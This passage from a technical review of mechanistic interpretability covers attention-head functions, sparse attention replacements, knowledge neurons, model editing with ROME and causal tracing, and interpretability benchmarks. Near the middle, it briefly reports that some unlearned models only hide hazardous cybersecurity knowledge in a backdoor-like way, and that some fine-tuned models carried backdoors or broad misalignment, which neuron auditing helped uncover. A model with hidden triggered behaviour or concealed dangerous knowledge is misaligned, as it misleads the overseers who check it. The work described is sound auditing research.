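| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

The effect is highly specific for capitals and much less so for comparatives. But removing so many heads at once tests them as a group, so it provides little evidence about any one head.

MAPS recovered the name movers and negative name movers of the names task in GPT-2 small, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations. It also found additional functions in every previously named head that Elhelo and Geva checked. They classified their 20 relations as algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic or translation. Among heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL had relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages depend on which relations are included.

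MAPS can't detect a job that can't be expressed as a mapping between single tokens. A previous-token head is one example, since its name depends on position and on the QK circuit. Coverage is also lower in early layers, possibly because their outputs don't yet correspond to vocabulary tokens. Given each head's most prominent mappings but no list of relations, GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

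### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs on attention outputs to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they selected the ten features with the largest share of their decoder weights in that head and looked at the text that activated them. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

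The SAE features for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes the random-looking ends of web links. To check this without SAEs, researchers ablated the head on test prompts for each task, which raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. A similar head had already been found in 2023, in a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks. On code, that head sometimes acts as an induction head, sometimes attends to recent tokens, and sometimes attends from one indented line to a more deeply indented one. Blocking its attention made the model's predictions worse in all three situations.

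Heads with the same name can also behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. Kissane and colleagues replaced the first of the two matching tokens in natural examples of such matches. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

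The 90% estimate depends on people recognising when features belong together. An induction head copies many different tokens, and Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token comes next by induction". That pattern is familiar enough to count as one job. They acknowledge that they may have missed less obvious patterns, which would make some heads with a single job look polysemantic.

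Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku show how studying a head on one task can mislead in different ways. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined them with a tool that displays a head's behaviour across general text. Earlier work had described the first head as helping to measure line width, by attending from one line break to an earlier one. The head also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Principal component analysis separated these behaviours into clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. In the year behaviour, the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the features had shown.

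The second head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, such as the label in a sentiment task or a speaker in a dialogue. The features that mark this content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Someone counting features could therefore classify this head as polysemantic, but Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has one broad job, which they haven't yet described precisely enough to test.

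Even a precise description can cover only part of what a head does. A third head attends from a country to a city that doesn't belong to it. In 98% of 185 test sentences listing four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern. In one, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the "a", so the third head was responding to a mismatch between countries that was not visible from the tokens alone.

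Luger and colleagues add that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. It can write each behaviour in a different direction, so later units can distinguish the behaviours using that head's output alone. A neuron writes along only one direction, so distinguishing its meanings also requires the outputs of other neurons.

### Jobs spread over several heads

Several heads can also share one job. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes that an uninterpretable head in a language model may be polysemantic or contribute to a distributed computation, and that these cases are hard to tell apart.

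Jermyn, Olah and Henighan described a version of this called attention head superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023. They trained one-layer transformers on tasks where the right prediction depends on both an earlier token and the current one. When a head attends to a token X, its OV circuit produces the same vector whatever the current token is. So one head attending to X can't predict U when the current token is P, V when it is Q and W when it is R. Two heads can do it if the first adds 2 to U's logit and 1.5 to W's, and the second adds 2 to V's and 1.5 to W's.

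| Current token | Heads attending to X | Logits of U, V and W | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | First | 2, 0, 1.5 | U |
| Q | Second | 0, 2, 1.5 | V |
| R | Both | 2, 2, 3 | W |

As with concept A in the two-neuron example, neither head predicts W by itself. In the trained models with more incompatible patterns than heads, each pattern depended on at least two heads.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* reports that the researchers later decided their example was closer to building complex features from simple ones, because it divided the work cleanly between two heads. The post instead proposes that if what a head should copy from one token depends on other tokens it isn't attending to, training may distribute the job over several heads whose outputs interfere.

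Heads can also share a job in a simpler way. Each of the six first-layer heads that Gibson combined in GPT-2 small can be understood alone, but later neurons respond to the sum of the heads' outputs.

### Sparse replacements for attention

If neither heads nor groups of heads are the right units, researchers can train a replacement with many more units, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which He and colleagues introduced, imitates a whole attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each one reads a single direction w_v and writes a single direction w_o. Its activation at position i is

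z_i = Σ_j a_ij (w_v · x_j),

and it adds z_i w_o to the output. Only the heads with the largest activations stay on at each token. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. The attention weights a_ij still come from queries and keys with many dimensions, because shrinking them hurt performance. Groups of Lorsa heads share these weights to save parameters.

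Lorsa found versions of induction, successor and copy-suppression heads. It also separated parts of arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, where three Lorsa heads move information about the first number in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, which together identify 36. In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties.

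A multi-token transcoder, developed at Anthropic, keeps the original attention patterns instead of learning new ones. Each feature has its own weighted combination of the heads' patterns, so it can collect information through several heads. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has combined interpretable attention with MLP transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the result, which people can use to trace circuits in Qwen3-1.7B.

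Other methods explain where a head attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, account for attention patterns by pairing features at the two positions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula. If z_i are the feature activations at the attending position and z′_j those at the attended position, the score before the softmax is

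Σ_i Σ_j z_i z′_j (q_i · k_j) / √d, plus bias terms,

where q_i and k_j are the feature directions after the head's query and key weights. For example, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. QK transcoders instead learn features for the queries and keys themselves, as nuppal did for GPT-2.

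About 25% of Lorsa's units draw on several original heads, according to He and colleagues, who take this as evidence of attention superposition. Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The two groups disagree partly about the standard of proof, because Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that makes sense only when the heads are viewed together. One Lorsa unit handles induction for the word "you" and depends almost equally on two heads of Pythia-160M, but both are recognisable induction heads. Luger and colleagues also warn that units with one output direction split a broad operation such as copying into many pieces. The unit for "you" may be one of those pieces, so the 25% doesn't measure how much superposition the original heads contain.

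### A previous-token head or a previous-token mechanism?

Parameter decomposition leads to a more direct conflict over previous-token heads. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD, head 1 of layer 1 (L1H1, counting from 0) is the clearest example, with about 60% of its attention going to the previous token. But one pair of subcomponents, q:316 in the query matrix and k:329 in the key matrix, produces this behaviour in most of the layer's heads.

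A subcomponent can do this because it writes to the queries or keys of every head. For head h, the QK circuit becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σ_{c,c′} v_c (u_c · u_c′) v_c′ᵀ,

where u_c and u_c′ are the parts written to head h. The reading directions v are the same for all heads, but the strength u_c · u_c′ can differ. This model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so the strength also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

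The weights are evidence that L1H1 shares a mechanism with other heads. In L1H1 and other heads, q:316 and k:329 interact strongly for nearby tokens and weakly or negatively for distant ones. Both subcomponents have their largest weights in L1H1 but also have substantial weights in other heads. The calculation depends partly on data, because Bushnaq and colleagues used average activations to decide whether each interaction raises or lowers attention. The mechanism is nearly always active, since the two subcomponents are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

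Ablating q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Because q:316 also interacts with other key subcomponents, this result alone doesn't isolate the pair's effect. In a second analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores, and attention to recent tokens again fell sharply across the heads. Both analyses measured only attention, so they don't show how much the model's predictions depend on the mechanism.

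L1H1 also shares another behaviour with other heads. The same q:316 interacts with k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". This pair directs attention to the boundaries between pieces of text, at different distances in different heads. L1H4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while in L1H1 the pair seems mainly to make boundary tokens attend to themselves. "Previous-token head" therefore describes only part of what L1H1 does, and other heads also attend to previous tokens.

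Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read, and found that most overlapped no more than chance would predict. This weakly suggests that the heads use the same pair to attend to the previous token but copy different information from that token.

At least one mechanism in the layer is less widely shared across heads. Subcomponent q:308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with key subcomponents for "it" and "there". Its weights are mostly in L1H3, with some in L1H5, so a single head is a fairly good unit for describing this mechanism, although the mechanism also connects verbs to unrelated instances of "it".

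VPD's training objective partly favours mechanisms that span heads. If several heads need the same query direction on nearly every token, one subcomponent covering all of them adds less to the loss than a separate one for each head. The shared direction can be a real property of the weights, but calling it one mechanism instead of several copies follows from how VPD counts subcomponents. The evidence also comes from a single 67-million-parameter model, and larger models may divide work among heads differently. VPD runs with different random seeds found only loosely similar directions.

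### Which heads drive in-context learning?

Researchers can agree on what heads do but disagree about which ones matter. Olsson and colleagues attribute most in-context learning (a model's use of information in its prompt) to induction heads. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones.

Function-vector heads are another candidate. Their outputs encode a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few examples, such as giving a word's opposite. To find them, researchers copy a head's average output from prompts with good examples into prompts with scrambled ones, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found little overlap between the leading induction heads and function-vector heads. Most induction heads were in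 early and middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper. Yin and Steinhardt concluded from ablations that function-vector heads drive in-context learning.

The two conclusions differ partly because they rest on different measures. Long texts repeat names and phrases, which induction heads can copy. In a task taught by examples, the right answer often appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to apply a rule. Induction heads could therefore matter more in long texts, and function-vector heads in tasks taught by examples.

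Olsson and colleagues also point out a drawback of their measure, which is that ablating most other heads appears to increase in-context learning. Suppose a model's loss is 4 early in a text and 3 later, an improvement of 1. If an ablation raises these losses to 5 and 3.4, the improvement grows to 1.6 even though the model has become worse at both points. This can happen when context helps the ablated model predict tokens that the intact model would have predicted without it.

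The two groups are also less distinct than their small overlap suggests, because function-vector heads have relatively high induction scores and induction heads have relatively high function-vector scores. Ablating one group may therefore remove some of the behaviour attributed to the other. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares ablating the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer with ablating the same number of random heads. This controls for general damage to the model but can't separate two functions that the same heads perform.

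## Does knowing a unit's function predict what changing it will do?

If a unit's label is right, a researcher should be able to use it to predict what changing the unit will do. Researchers can test this by steering or by model editing, which alters weights or activations so that the model gives a different answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as one of the most direct ways to check whether a feature influences the output or is merely correlated with it. But research on how models recall facts has shown that an intervention can change the output as planned even when the researcher is wrong about what the unit does.

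### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. A prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" tests one fact. Their dataset covers 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with about nine phrasings for each relation. They chose neurons for each fact in three steps:

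1. For each phrasing, they scored every neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer with integrated gradients, moving one neuron at a time from zero in 20 steps.
2. They kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. They discarded neurons that passed for only a few phrasings, since these might respond to the wording. The cutoff started at 70% of phrasings and moved until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

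This left an average of 4.1 of BERT's 36,864 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cutoff to make it small. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

Zeroing the neurons assigned to a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect in either test.

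The first result is not very surprising, because the method selects neurons that lower the right answer's probability when zeroed, and the test then zeroes them. When only one neuron's activation varies, its integrated gradient equals the drop in that probability from zeroing it, apart from the error of approximating the integral with only 20 steps.

Text from the web gives more independent evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.49 on passages that contained both halves of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.02 on passages that contained only the first half. But the two neurons for Dublin averaged 6.36 on a passage calling it "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and only 1.27 on one calling it Ireland's most iconic destination, so they may respond to mentions of capitals as much as to the fact about Dublin.

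More recent work also chooses neurons by the effect of removing them. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) averages GPT-2 Large's final-layer activations over 2,000 hateful sentences and feeds the result back into the model as if it were a token. It then ranks neurons by how much zeroing each one changes the probabilities of hate-related words. The score adds up absolute changes, so a neuron that suppresses those words can rank as high as one that promotes them. Calling a neuron a "concept neuron" for hate therefore doesn't tell a researcher whether zeroing it will make those words more or less likely.

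### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the procedure for finding knowledge neurons to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "those" has to match a plural noun. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made "these" less likely, along with plural words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". Most singular words became more likely.

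It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together, not a rule of grammar. They likewise argue that knowledge neurons store patterns of token expression rather than facts.

The edits were also too weak to change most answers. After the edit, BERT still preferred the right determiner in 94.8% of the sentences, down from 100%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. These rates are compatible with the 29% drop in probability that Dai and colleagues measured, since an answer with a probability of 0.80 would still have a probability of 0.57 after such a drop.

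Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a stronger method introduced by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022, adds a rank-one matrix to the second weight matrix of one MLP block. In tests by Niu and colleagues on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME produced the new answer at least 96% of the time, but the change often didn't carry over to equivalent statements. After one edit, GPT-2 XL's answer for a toothache was a lawyer, but its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. After another, the model gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

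These failures show that ROME did not replace the fact in any general sense, but they are weaker evidence about where the model stored the original fact. A model could store the link from Canada to its capital separately from the link from the capital to Canada, in which case an accurate edit to the first would leave the second unchanged. Even if the criticism is right, these neurons can still be described more modestly as making certain words more likely in certain contexts.

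### Where a fact is located and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a form of denoising. They add random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in one example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers and measure the recovery:

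tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

On average, this pointed to MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. ROME edits there worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for each of 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly. Causal tracing located many of them outside the layers that researchers usually edit. If location mattered, edits at layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, should have worked best for facts located there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to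 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate is part of the explanation. It averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer's poor results probably also account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so the high success rate may not be the whole explanation.

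The two-neuron example shows that correctly locating a function can fail to predict where an edit will work. Editing either neuron can make the network report A when the input is B, even though B activates only h1.

| Edit | h1 on B | h2 on B | y on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 = ReLU(A + 2B) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 = ReLU(A + B + C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both edits leave y unchanged on A and C. The second edit succeeds completely, although h2 had no part in the network's original response to B. A transformer has many more places where such an edit can work, because every layer adds to the residual stream. An edited layer can add a new answer strong enough to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one came from. Causal tracing can therefore correctly identify where information about a fact passes through the intact model, even when an edit succeeds at a different layer.

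Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task closer to tracing, which they call Fact Forcing. The edit has to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, instead of a false answer to a normal prompt. Tracing effects were related to editing success on this task, as one would expect if the earlier mismatch arose because tracing and editing tested different things. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

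"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always show how best to change it. Niu and colleagues disagree, arguing that both methods change only MLP blocks and that an account of the whole circuit, including attention, could guide edits better. The GPT-J results don't rule this out, because causal tracing identifies a location without explaining what happens there.

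### Several paths to one fact

Newer evidence helps to explain why knowledge neurons had such weak effects. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons with related meanings, that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, and that the model recalls facts through several paths.

Suppose four paths each add 1 to the right answer's logit lead over its nearest rival. If only these two answers are possible, a lead of 4 gives the right one a probability of 0.98. Removing one path lowers the lead to 3 and the probability to 0.95. The path's label correctly predicts that the probability will fall, but the right answer keeps its lead until all four paths are removed, and self-repair could preserve that lead even longer.

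A single neuron can still determine which answer a model gives, as in the Dallas example, where one neuron switched the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". But that neuron affected only the answer, and making the model forget that Austin is the capital of Texas would be a different kind of change.

The same difference between giving an answer and having the information matters when developers try to delete knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The mechanism resembles a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a particular cue switches on. A low WMDP score shows that the edit suppresses the answers, but the facts may still be in the weights.

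### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neuron labels are useful for detecting and steering behaviour. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and the tokens that the J-lens associates with their output. Neither method needed labelled examples, unlike the trained classifiers used for comparison.

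The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than the trained classifiers. Steering depends on a neuron's output rather than the trigger that detection depends on, and the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods.

A researcher who steers a model with a neuron's output vector chooses the vector's strength, which the context would normally determine. Successful steering therefore doesn't show when the model uses the vector without intervention. For example, a neuron that is active on one token in 10,000 could supply an excellent steering vector but have little effect on ordinary text.

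The labels also helped with changes made by fine-tuning, which researchers had not designed neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. Some of these models had backdoors, and others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training or had picked up traits from seemingly unrelated data. Fine-tuning had reused functions that neurons already had, and looking at neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This supports the labels, because a description of the original neuron would be little help if fine-tuning had given it an unrelated function.

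A stricter test predicts how much each output will change. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this for directions instead of neurons, in 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. Let v_s be the J-lens direction for a word s. If someone steers along v_s, scaled to length 1, the predicted change for another word t is proportional to

v_t · v_s.

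In 18 of the 19 models, steering toward a word s just past the middle layer made s the top prediction for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. The predicted and measured changes for the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled. The J-lens is based on very small changes, but its predictions remain informative for changes large enough to alter the top word, though they leave a good deal unexplained. The depth of the intervention also matters. In Qwen3-8B, steering succeeded for only 52% of words at the standard depth but 98.7% at a later one.

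### Rewriting emoticon predictions

ROME calculates a weight change that will produce a chosen answer, so it can succeed without anyone knowing what the layer does. With VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues instead used their understanding of the model's subcomponents to rewrite by hand the part of its algorithm involved in predicting emoticons such as ":)". They present the result as a proof of concept that people can edit a model in a predictable way.

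VPD suits this kind of edit because its subcomponents are pieces of the model's own weights. A researcher who understands a transcoder feature still has to work out which of the original weights to change. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one reason for decomposing parameters instead of activations.

An edit planned from a unit's label is better evidence for that label than an edit found by optimisation, because a wrong label would probably lead to the wrong change. The result also gives some support to Niu and colleagues' view that a fuller mechanistic account can guide editing. But it covers only one behaviour in a model with 67 million parameters. Side effects are a particular concern because VPD failed under longer adversarial searches.

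### What a successful edit supports

A successful edit shows that a particular change to a unit is sufficient to alter the output on the inputs tested. As Hase and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the unit is necessary for the behaviour, that it is the best place to edit, or that editing elsewhere couldn't have the same effect.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The unit normally does this work | Ablate or patch it on ordinary inputs |
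| It does the work alone | Keep it and ablate the other units |
| It represents the fact, not one form of words | Try synonyms, paraphrases and reversed statements |
| It does nothing else | Measure changes on unrelated text |

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Zeroing BERT's plural neuron rarely changed which determiner the model preferred, but it shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words largely as expected from its label. Someone who recorded only the preferred word would have wrongly concluded that the neuron had almost nothing to do with grammatical number.

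## Can an assignment be checked against a known answer?

Since nobody knows the true functions of the units in a trained language model, researchers have looked for firmer checks than editing. They build networks that carry out an algorithm they chose, score methods on shared benchmarks, and apply them to untrained networks.

### Transformers with a built-in algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects other positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

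One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model does this in two steps:

1. An MLP block sets a variable to 1 at every "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. An attention head averages this variable over all the positions so far.

A transformer can be compiled from a known program, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a c x" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x" and one holds the fraction. If a method assigns a function to the MLP block or the attention head, anyone can check that label against the program.

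Compiled models don't closely resemble trained ones. Each variable has its own dimensions, orthogonal to all the others, so nothing is in superposition, and most weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues made two compiled models more realistic by learning a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition.

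Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train an ordinary transformer to follow a known algorithm. They assign each step of the algorithm to a head or an MLP block, then train the model on three requirements:

1. It must give the right output.
2. Copying a step's value from one input into a run on another must have the same effect in the transformer as in the algorithm.
3. Copying the value of a component with no assigned step must not change the output.

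They added the third requirement to an older training method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so the intended circuit was not the whole mechanism. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the names circuit.

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of these models, measuring how well each method's scores separated the circuit's connections from all others. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, did best, and edge attribution with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it. A learned mask over connections was close behind. A learned mask over whole units was clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004), a clearer difference than earlier comparisons with hand-made circuits had found. Plain edge attribution also did poorly.

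Part of ACDC's lead may come from the training. The second and third requirements replace an activation with its value on another input, as ACDC does. Gupta and colleagues also found that training to perfect agreement had left very small gradients, which may explain the weak results of plain edge attribution. The "known" circuit also depends partly on the test. Under mean ablation, only the circuit's components affected the output, but under zero ablation, others did too. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although they consider zero ablation unreliable.

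They call the collection a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small models won't give faithful results on large ones. But small models can also be harder in some respects, as the tiny gradients show.

They did not test SAEs, because each model performs a single task and has too few features to need superposition. Korznikov and colleagues partly fill this gap with synthetic data, on which most SAE designs recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features. But this tests whether an SAE finds the directions used to generate the data, not whether it finds directions that a network computes with.

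### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on ordinary trained models. It has no known answers for these models, so it scores methods by the results of interventions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's two tracks and reports on a competition based on them.

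In the circuit localisation track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The evaluation keeps the highest-ranked fraction p, gives the rest their values from a second prompt, and measures faithfulness F(p) with the logit difference. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and computes two scores:

Circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

Circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |F(p) − 1| dp.

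A higher CPR means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. A CMD of 0 means circuits of every size favour it exactly as strongly as the full model does. In the competition, averaging three gradient methods and a learned mask gave the best CPR scores. Another entry did especially well on CMD by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between data samples. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall.

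In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported in their study of the neuron basis that relevance patching was the best attribution method on the benchmark. As of September 2026, Matryoshka attribution had the highest average CPR on the official leaderboard, at 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

A CPR score of 5.6 means that the circuits raise the logit difference on average more than five times as far as the full model does, relative to a run in which every component takes its value from the second prompt. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. The CMD of the same circuits would be at least 4.6, a worse match than random circuits, which score about 0.7. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution to maximise the logit difference, which CPR rewards. The result is strong evidence that the method finds components that promote the right answer, but much weaker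 evidence that it finds everything the model uses, including components that oppose that answer.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. The score also gives large circuits too much weight. Circuits with up to a tenth of the components account for only about a tenth of the score, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 simply because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. In the competition's results, attribution patching of whole components scored between 0.26 and 0.30 on the names task in all four models, barely above the random ranking.

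An alternative measure, compactness, is how often a circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. Circuits with 0.1% to 10% of the components therefore account for two thirds of the score. A version of Matryoshka attribution trained more often on small circuits beats integrated gradients on this measure. Compactness does not capture partial effects too small to change which answer the model scores higher.

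The causal-variable track starts with a hypothesis about what a model computes. For example, a model might represent Paris's continent separately from its country. A method has to find the part of an activation vector that carries the continent. If it succeeds, copying that part from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the continent the model gives for Paris to Asia, but leave the country as France. The score is the percentage of such swaps with the predicted result. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

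| What the method may swap | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition | Position of the right choice | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from labelled pairs | 75 | 54 | 77 | 94 |
| Single coordinates | 68 | 47 | 66 | 86 |
| SAE features | 64 | 38 | 58 | 80 |
| Principal components | 62 | 37 | 53 | 65 |
| The whole vector | 53 | 35 | 46 | 77 |

The first row uses distributed alignment search, which finds directions by gradient descent on the swaps. The next three rows use a learned mask to select which coordinates, features or components to swap. Single coordinates beat SAE features in all 12 comparisons across Llama and Gemma-2-2B, although SAE features were one percentage point ahead in three of them when each method used its best layer.

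These results are stronger evidence against SAEs than for neurons. In the benchmark, a neuron is any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it, and these vectors can come from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The mask can also select many coordinates at once, so a high score doesn't show that any one of them has a describable function. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as small as those built from SAE features, but they studied different units and a different task.

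### Random networks and a microprocessor

If a method gives equally good results on trained and untrained networks, those results can't be evidence of learned functions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated the feature.

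In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, so the test can produce low scores. Trained models had a clearer advantage at smaller sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

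The descriptions of the random networks' features may well be accurate. Each token has its own embedding, and a random network can preserve enough of the differences between embeddings for an SAE to find a feature that fires on one particular word. "Fires on this word" is then a true statement about the feature's trigger, but training had no part in it. Heap and colleagues looked for this by measuring how widely a feature's activation spreads over tokens:

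entropy = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. It rose through the layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones, whose features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Accurate labels for token-specific features are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, while accurate labels for more abstract features in later layers are better evidence.

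The result of this control also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Individual words are meaningful and rare before any network processes them, but a useful chess concept such as a fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces.

Another control compares a proposed unit with a random direction in the same model. This control is easy to beat because activations vary far more along some directions than others. If a 1,000-dimensional activation has a variance of 1,000 along one direction and 1 along each of the rest, the average variance along a random direction is only about 2. A method that merely picked the most variable direction would therefore look far better than chance. A fairer control uses directions between pairs of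 real activations, or random mixtures of learned features, since these also reflect how the activations are distributed.

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers had designed and fully understood. They disabled transistors one at a time in a simulation of the chip running three video games, and found some that only one game needed. The results were correct for those games, but calling such a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because the transistors carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition. Attention heads can also be misnamed after the only task that exposed them. Non-negative factorisation of the chip's activity found components related to its clock and to reading and writing memory, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

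### Several explanations of one network

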